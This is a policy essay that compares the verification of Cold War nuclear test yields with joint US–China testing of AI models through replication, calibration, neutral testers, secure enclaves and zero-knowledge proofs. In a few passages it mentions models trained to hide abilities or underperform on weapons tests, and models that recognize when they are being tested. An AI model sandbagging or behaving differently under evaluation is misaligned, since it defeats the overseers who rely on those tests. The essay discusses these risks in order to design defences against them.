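According to the published constants, a test at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, so the full correction is to subtract 0.40 from the Semipalatinsk magnitude before using the Nevada formula. If an analyst subtracts only 0.20, the same test comes out at about 265 kilotons. Using a smaller correction to avoid missing violations therefore made false accusations much more likely.

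Some Americans suspected the opposite fault. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented the 1977 correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, because tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now appeared to comply. The suspicion was understandable, since Carter wanted a complete test ban, which gave him a motive to prefer a forgiving formula. But the case for the correction did not depend on his motives. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists independent evidence of hot rock under the western United States, including heat flow and electrical conductivity measurements. The government raised the correction several times as such evidence accumulated.

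### Uncertainty as an accusation

Random error remains even after a perfect correction. American officials usually described their seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower. The chance that two such tests would both be measured within the legal limit was less than one in 1,600, if their errors were independent.

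Seismologists could also have reduced the random error by using several kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

Combining three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two gives an estimate accurate to a factor of e^(0.693 ÷ 1.732), or about 1.5. But combining methods does not reduce the geological error, because a wrong assumption about the rock can push every estimate in the same direction. To remove that error, somebody had to measure an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

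The Office of Technology Assessment applied the same standard to both countries. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, and about the same number of American tests appeared to exceed it when analysts used the same method. Any country that tests right up to a limit will produce some readings above it. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. Their conclusion deserved extra weight because the laboratory had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union.

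The accusation nevertheless persisted. In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This reasoning was mistaken, because a measurement that can't distinguish a legal test from an illegal one shouldn't change the observer's earlier belief.

Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether a test limit could be verified opposed further limits. Van der Vink and Paine themselves favored a test ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account and that study are not independent.

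### Private scientists go first

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985 and did not resume them until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet explosions to record. Scientists could still use them to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

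The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size near the test site. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint American–Soviet explosions in September 1987, which were probably the ones carried out under the agreement. Two 9-ton explosions registered magnitudes of about 3.1, but a 20-ton explosion broke through the surface and registered only 2.7. The size of the signal therefore depended on how the explosive was buried as well as on the region's geology. The explosions were also thousands of times smaller than 150 kilotons, so they could not settle the argument about the largest Soviet tests.

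The project proved that Moscow would let Americans put instruments close to its main nuclear test site. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. In April 1988, a group of American universities and the Geological Survey arranged a longer-term network with the Soviet Academy.

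### Two explosions and two methods

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so technicians can estimate the yield from its speed.

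The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, which would put most readings of a 150-kiloton test between about 115 and 195 kilotons. But the method depends on the surrounding rock, and a one-meter error in the distance to the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, noted that such methods are more intrusive than seismology. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because it needs a hole drilled beforehand.

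The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated it at the Soviet site. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government liked CORRTEX for its limitations, because discussing it would delay a complete test ban.

The experiment let the two sides try both methods on the same explosions. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. On August 17, Soviet specialists watched and measured an American test, Kearsarge, in Nevada. On September 14, American specialists did the same for a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk.

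According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the Americans' preferred method had shown that they broke the treaty. The chief American negotiator had already said the yield was clearly below the limit.

He may well have been right. A reading of 163 is only 1.16 times 140, well within the claimed factor of 1.3. American officials also had good reason to treat the high reading as measurement error, because they knew what yield their own designers had planned. For 12 years, Soviet officials had had the same reason to doubt high readings of their own tests, but the American government had not taken their word.

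### What the experiment settled

The White House saw the experiment as a success for CORRTEX. On the day of the second test, it said the results should allow Moscow to accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988). Supporters of seismology could also claim success, since the Soviet stations' estimate for the Nevada test had apparently come closer to the planned yield.

American estimates of Soviet yields then fell, for past tests as well as current ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that this happened because government experts had learned more about Soviet geology, developed new ways to analyze the signals and calibrated their seismic estimates with on-site measurements. The committee ruled out any major Soviet violation since 1976. It could not rule out a few slight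 ones, but doubted they would have had a military purpose. In February 1990 the government had already dropped the phrase "likely" violation from its annual report to Congress, which said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

The experiment was only partly responsible for the outcome. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same conclusion three months before the first explosion, and relations between the two countries had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The experiment added a measurement at the Soviet site by the method the accusers trusted, so they would have found it hard to dismiss the result as the work of naive seismologists.

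Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. The Soviet Union had told Washington the yields of five earlier tests, and the two countries had measured the September explosion together, but the US government refused to publish any of these yields, even though Moscow had apparently agreed. But in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and all four readings matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also found a very good fit between the magnitudes of Soviet tests and the yields that Russia had announced in the early 1990s.

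### The 1990 protocol

On June 1, 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol. Each side could send inspectors to any test planned to exceed 35 kilotons. Above 50 kilotons, it could also use CORRTEX and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the other country. These thresholds made it much harder to cheat on the 150-kiloton limit, because a country would have to disguise a test above the limit as one small enough to avoid these checks. The Senate committee estimated that the huge underground cavity needed to muffle a 300-kiloton explosion would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

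The protocol also restricted what the visitors could learn. The host could escort them everywhere and search their equipment, and special devices kept the instruments from recording more than the protocol allowed. These rules addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections reveal too much. Even so, the committee warned that Soviet inspectors might spy on American weapons programs and complained that nobody had finished assessing the risk.

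The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, on October 24, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion. The protocol mattered more because it set a precedent for intrusive inspection and ended a long dispute. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main benefit was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

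### What carries over to AI

The error at Semipalatinsk resembles some disagreements over AI test scores. Singapore's low mathematics score for Llama 3.1 rose almost to the American score after the teams compared their programs, but nobody has made the same comparison for the gap between Concordia AI's and CAISI's results on Cybench. If American and Chinese testers ran the same model, they could find out how much of such a gap comes from their methods before arguing about motives. Several proposals for AI testing build on this idea.

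Reciprocal access is harder to copy for AI. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each opened a test site to the other. American testers can already download the leading Chinese models, while the strongest American models are closed. An equal exchange would therefore require American companies to give up more than Chinese ones, and the US government would need another reason to agree.

Private scientists can make it easier for governments to cooperate on AI, as they did on nuclear testing. Concordia AI and FAR.AI have already held a joint workshop in Shanghai. But the Soviet Academy was a state institution, and the American environmentalists could not have installed any instruments without the Soviet government's approval. Their project was at least as much evidence of that government's willingness to cooperate as of what scientists could do by themselves.

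### Why a model is harder to measure than a bomb

An explosion has only one yield, so if two instruments give different yields, at least one is wrong. Scientists can check both by analyzing the radioactive debris, which gives the yield to within about 10%. An AI model's score has no such reference, because a larger token budget can raise the score without either figure being an error. Before two governments could calibrate their tests, they would have to agree on how much effort a tester should make and what tools the model should have.

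A calibration also stays valid much longer for a nuclear test site than for an AI model. Once the Americans understood the geology of Semipalatinsk, they could correct their estimates of tests from years earlier. An AI developer can release a new version within months, and models differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. A correction that makes American and Chinese scores match for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

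Cheating may also be harder to detect in AI evaluations than in nuclear tests. Exploding a bomb in a large cavity can make its seismic signal up to 70 times smaller, but digging the cavity is slow, expensive and visible. A developer might be able to train a model to hide an ability during tests without doing anything a satellite could see. Some models also recognize tests even though nobody intended them to.

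Seismic waves cross borders, so stations around the world can detect and identify any explosion near 150 kilotons. This allowed independent scientists to question the American accusations years before the two governments cooperated. An AI model that a company uses only internally produces no comparable signal. Outsiders may not know it exists, and they have no raw data with which to challenge a government's claims about it.

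The American and Soviet scientists also started with an agreed limit, 150 kilotons. The American arms control agency had suggested 75, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 overnight because the defense secretary insisted on it. The figure did not come from a precise scientific judgement about danger, but it gave the scientists a definite question to answer, which was whether a test had exceeded it. The United States and China have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, so even a perfectly calibrated test could not yet show whether either side had broken one.

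## Ways to run a test that both governments could believe

The closest AI equivalent of the 1988 nuclear experiment would be for American and Chinese testers to measure the same model by the same rules. The difficulty depends mostly on what each side wants to keep secret. If the weights and the questions are both public, the two sides need little more than good records. If the developer keeps the weights secret and the tester keeps the questions secret, they need a neutral party, special hardware or a mathematical proof.

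### The same open model, with the rules fixed first

In the simplest design, both governments download the same open-weight model and test it separately under a protocol they wrote together beforehand. The protocol specifies the exact weights file, the questions, the prompts, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the scoring program. It also sets how large a gap between the two scores counts as a disagreement.

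The size of the gap between the two governments' scores matters because models answer partly at random. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two honest runs will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20. With 1,000 such tasks, that threshold falls to about 4 points. Unless the two sides agree beforehand on how large a gap to accept as chance, each can attribute a gap to chance or bad faith, whichever suits it. In its guidance on statistical validity, NIST makes the related argument that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing their results.

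One way is for each side to give the other its questions and test code, so that each can try to reproduce the other's score. The two sides can prevent much of the possible cheating by recording a hash of a model's published weights before they exchange questions. The developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so the exchange can't spoil that model's result. Each side could write half of the questions, so that neither could choose only subjects on which its own models do well. Developers could train later models on those questions, so the testers would need new ones for each test.

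A government could still run the test in private first and pull out if it disliked the result. Setting a publication date would at least make the withdrawal visible. Reporting a false score is riskier than withdrawing, because the other side can repeat the run and compare logs to see where the answers differ. UK AISI says the allied testing network now gives its members guidance on keeping such logs.

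Parts of this design already exist. CAISI reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores before running its own tests, but without a protocol that both sides had accepted. No American and Chinese government bodies appear to have tried the full design. The design would also provide no information about the strongest American models, because they are closed.

### Calibrating on reference models

Each government will want to use its own methods for some subjects, especially weapons. The two can still compare their methods through a calibration. Each side would use its own methods to test the same older open-weight models from both countries, and they would publish how their results differ before testing anything sensitive.

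Suppose the American tester scores five reference models 30, 34, 29, 33 and 34 points higher than the Chinese tester does. The gaps average 32 points and vary little, so a reader could convert the Chinese tester's score for a sixth model into an American one to within about 7 points. If the gaps were 5, 50, 20, 60 and 25 points, the average would still be 32, but the conversion would be useless because it could be wrong by almost 70 points. The apparent gap between Concordia AI's and CAISI's results on Cybench involves only one model, so nobody can tell whether it reflects a steady difference in method.

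The two sides would exchange scores and settings for models that are no longer especially dangerous, and neither would have to reveal its secret questions. A tester could cheat by using one set-up for the calibration and another for the real test. The protocol could make this harder by requiring testers to rerun a few reference models alongside every new one and publish those scores too. The reruns would also show when a conversion had gone out of date.

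The allied institutes did something similar in their first joint exercise. If American and Chinese officials exchange testing practices, as Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected, Cybench would be a good place to start, since it is public and both sides have used it.

### A neutral tester

The developer of a closed model is unlikely to let a rival government examine the model, but might give access to a tester from neither country. The two governments would supply questions or approve the tester's, and would receive a score or a verdict.

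Existing independent evaluators are mostly independent of companies, not of countries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such auditing, and describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a US-based non-profit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that he thinks AI companies shouldn't judge their own work. Americans may well see AVERI as neutral between OpenAI and the public, but a Chinese official would see an American organization whose co-founder used to work for an American developer.

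The United States and China could each name one assessor and let those two choose a third, as the parties to an arbitration often do. Another precedent is the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose members were nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, including China. That panel only gives technical feedback on the report and endorses no policy. Governments would fight much harder over the membership of a body that held unreleased model weights and could declare a model dangerous.

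Funding is a further difficulty. A fixed fee, like the one DeepSeek agreed with Concordia AI, removes the reward for a particular result, but a tester may still hope the client will hire it again. Equal contributions from both governments, paid several years ahead, would reduce the temptation to please a client. The tester would also need enough money to do the work well. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting on AI assurance, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models.

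A rival could bribe or infiltrate a neutral tester, but a tester under some suspicion can still be useful. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that the rival controls the tester, and that a controlled tester would clear every model. Using the first section's figures for a trusted tester, a clean report would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 7%, compared with 3% if the reader fully trusted the tester.

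A developer could also cheat by giving the tester a safer model than the one it sells, and a neutral tester would be no better able than any other to notice.

Singapore has come closest to this role. In August 2026 Google announced that the Singapore AI Safety Institute had tested one of Google's closed models with questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. The institute ran the test without seeing the model's weights, using questions that Google did not see.

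### Testing inside secure hardware

The Singapore test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The developer can therefore send in the model's weights, and the tester can send in the questions, without either seeing what the other sent.

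Both sides need to know what software is running in the enclave, since a program that copied the questions out to the developer would defeat the purpose. They find out through a procedure called attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can recognize the chip's signature.
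2. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control.
3. The chip signs a report that contains all these hashes and a new public key for sending data to this particular enclave.
4. Each party supplies a random number, which the report must include. This prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. Each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to trust.
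6. If everything matches, the developer sends its weights and the tester sends its questions through encrypted channels that only the enclave can open. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what the software does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the hashes match. Each government could do this itself, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers.

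Developers may also want to hide parts of the code that runs their model, and testers may want to hide parts of the code that analyzes its answers. PySyft, a program from the American non-profit OpenMined, lets them do so if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small first trial in 2024, in which OpenMined and staff from UK AISI and Anthropic ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The team warned that in larger systems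 the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to test AI when models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. They expect the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement doesn't mention testing with foreign governments, but OpenMined's PySyft software is open-source, so Chinese engineers could inspect the same software that CAISI is learning to use.

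In August 2026 Google announced two tests of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, one by Singapore and one by AVERI. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the 2024 trial had used only public material, so this was the first time both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends the method for highly sensitive work such as hacking tests and tests by government bodies.

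Google still held a powerful position because it owned the model and the cloud service, and its own systems signed and verified the attestation report. Its engineers found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and plan to work on them. An American non-profit might reasonably accept this set-up, but a Chinese ministry that sent secret questions to it would largely be trusting Google.

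The method also has to work for bigger models. AVERI's test used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone. Nobody has yet shown that a large cluster of enclaves can protect a leading model's secrets.

The two sides also have to decide what comes out of the enclave. The tester needs the answers, not just a score, to check the grading by hand, but it could also use them for distillation. Releasing them is probably a small risk for a short test, because 600 answers are very little training material compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's accusation.

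### Mathematical proof of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers it uses, and requires no trust in a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The tester sends a question and a random number that determines any random choices the model makes. The developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof later without seeing the weights.

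The tester can then grade the answers and compute the score itself. For a hacking test, it could run the simulated network on its own computers and ask for a proof of each command the model issues. The developer can't switch models after making the commitment or rerun a question until it gets an answer it likes, but it sees the questions, which it can't do in an enclave. The commitment stops it from training the tested model on them, though it could still use them to train the next one.

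The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier proof system, on Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof covers one forward pass, the calculation that produces a single token. At that speed, a machine would need about 65 hours to prove one token for each of 600 questions. If every answer had 1,000 tokens and the machine proved them one at a time, it would need more than seven years.

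Newer systems avoid much of this repetition by proving a whole answer at once. *NanoZK* (2026) also describes saving time by splitting the proof by the model's layers, so that many machines can work on it together. Even so, in the earlier work that *Sable* (2026) reviews, proofs took up to 15 minutes for the largest language models, which had 13 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is nearly 80 times as large.

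*Sable* also identifies two difficulties that faster computers won't remove. Proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to serve a precisely defined whole-number version of its model. The arithmetic also starts again from zero at about 2 billion. Numbers in a single step of a language model can reach about 1 billion, so designers have to keep every number below that limit, or a wrong sum could look right.

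*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the values along one path through the network, which a tester can check in about 12 milliseconds. But each check covers only part of the calculation and reveals the weights along that path, so a rival who ran enough checks could collect pieces of the model. The method would be better suited to a customer checking that a provider is honest than to two hostile governments.

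No government appears to have used cryptographic proofs in a published test of a leading model.

### What remains unproved

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can both establish that particular weights produced particular answers. That does not show that the model in use is safe, which is what a rival government cares about.

| Claim | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| These weights produced this score | Yes, if the chip and the software are sound | Yes |
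| The tester did not see the weights | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| The developer did not see the questions | Yes, on the same condition | No, in the usual design |
| Customers get the tested model | No | Only for answers that come with a proof |
| The tester brought out the model's full ability | No | No |
| The method works for the largest models | Not yet shown | Not at present |

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell another one. One remedy is to publish a commitment to the tested model and require proofs that a random sample of answers to customers came from it. If a developer used a different model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that a developer makes a commitment once, when it publishes the model, and can reuse it in later audits. But spot checks on customers'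 answers can't reveal a model that the developer uses only internally. They also don't cover the filters and tools around a model, which can make the same weights safer or more dangerous.

Neither technology ensures that the tester elicits a model's full abilities. If a tester uses a small token budget or poor tools, the proof will still certify the low score. Secret questions help a little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices that work alongside AI chips, notes that they stop a developer from training a model to underperform on those specific tasks. But a model that had learned to do badly on anything resembling a weapons question would still underperform. To check for this, a tester may need to retrain the model, and the developer would have to agree in advance to let the enclave do so.

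Hardware is hardest to trust when a rival makes it. The two pilots used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. An enclave protects its users only if the chip maker doesn't help the other side. Beijing could fear that Washington would force an American chip maker to help, and Washington would have the same fear about a Chinese chip.

Running the test twice, once on each country's hardware, would make the score more believable but the model weights and test questions less secure. Suppose each country's chip has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that lets that country's government read the contents and change the result. If the chances are independent, the chance that both chips are compromised is only 0.25%, so a false score from one would probably differ from the score from the other. But the weights and questions would leak if either chip were compromised, and the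 chance of that rises from 5% with one chip to almost 10% with two.

The two governments could use the second machine only for models and questions whose exposure they could accept. That would test the hardware without putting secrets at risk, just as calibration on old models checks the testers.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for kinds of safety research that rivals could do together at an acceptable risk. They assessed four areas for the risk that cooperation might advance dangerous AI abilities for everyone, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

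| Area | What rivals might work on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about models and computing power | Inspectors learn about hardware; a partner hides a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, definitions of incidents | Governments steer the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computers | A partner misuses the equipment or tampers with it |
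| Evaluations | Test questions, elicitation methods, joint tests | Methods improve the rival's models; weapons or hacking knowledge leaks |

They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise against working on all four. They reasoned that the United States and China could more safely build a secure testing system together than show each other the most sensitive tests to be run in it. They suggested developing such tools in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, so that someone is more likely to find a hidden backdoor.

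Rivals have shared security technology before without sharing what it protected. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other with cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. An enclave that releases only an agreed score would similarly limit what the other side learns.

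The study's 22 authors all work at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might rank the risks differently. However, Bucknall and colleagues report that an unofficial dialogue between Western and Chinese academics also picked out verification as a subject for joint work, which is some evidence of agreement.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed think tank in Beijing, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks without sharing their models' parameters. Common terms fall under the protocols in the table, which are among the easier things to share. They would also be useful, since Fudan University and UK AISI reached different conclusions about self-replication largely because they defined it differently. Washington and Beijing don't yet use the same name for the subject of their official talks.

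With common terms, a threshold could be written to mean the same thing in both languages, though the terms would not show whether a particular model is dangerous. Liu's condition about parameters would matter mostly to American companies, since the leading Chinese ones already publish theirs.

### Objections to testing together

One objection is that joint tests would make the rival's models stronger. The clearest example is sharing elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Developers could also use a good test of hacking ability as a target when improving their models. These are reasons not to share new elicitation methods or weapons questions, but they apply much less to a calibration with old models and public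 questions, where each side would reveal mainly how it scores answers and how long it lets a model work.

Critics can also object that a joint test would give the other side's institutions and products undeserved respectability. A developer might advertise a narrow result as proof that its model is safe, and a government might use a seat on the joint body to promote its own standards. Bucknall and colleagues accept that countries and companies often do this in standard-setting, citing Chinese influence on telecommunications standards. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

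The two governments could limit the problem by publishing only measurements, with no certificate or overall grade, and by agreeing beforehand to publish bad results. Neither would have to endorse the other's broader idea of AI safety. If a company misrepresented the result, anyone could check its advertisement against the published scores. Part of the objection would remain, because taking part as an equal has some diplomatic value in itself. Governments routinely accept this in arms control when they think the information is worth having.

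A third concern is that officials who oppose restrictions could delay them by insisting that both sides first agree on a perfect test, much as some American officials valued CORRTEX for the delay it would cause. Secure enclaves for the largest models may take years to develop, and cryptographic proofs probably longer, so waiting for them would leave several generations of AI untested.

Replication and calibration don't require that wait. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro within a week of its release, and a Chinese laboratory could have downloaded the same weights on the same day. An agreement could also state that each government may still restrict a model while the joint work continues. If a government used the unfinished work as a reason to do nothing, its critics could cite that clause.
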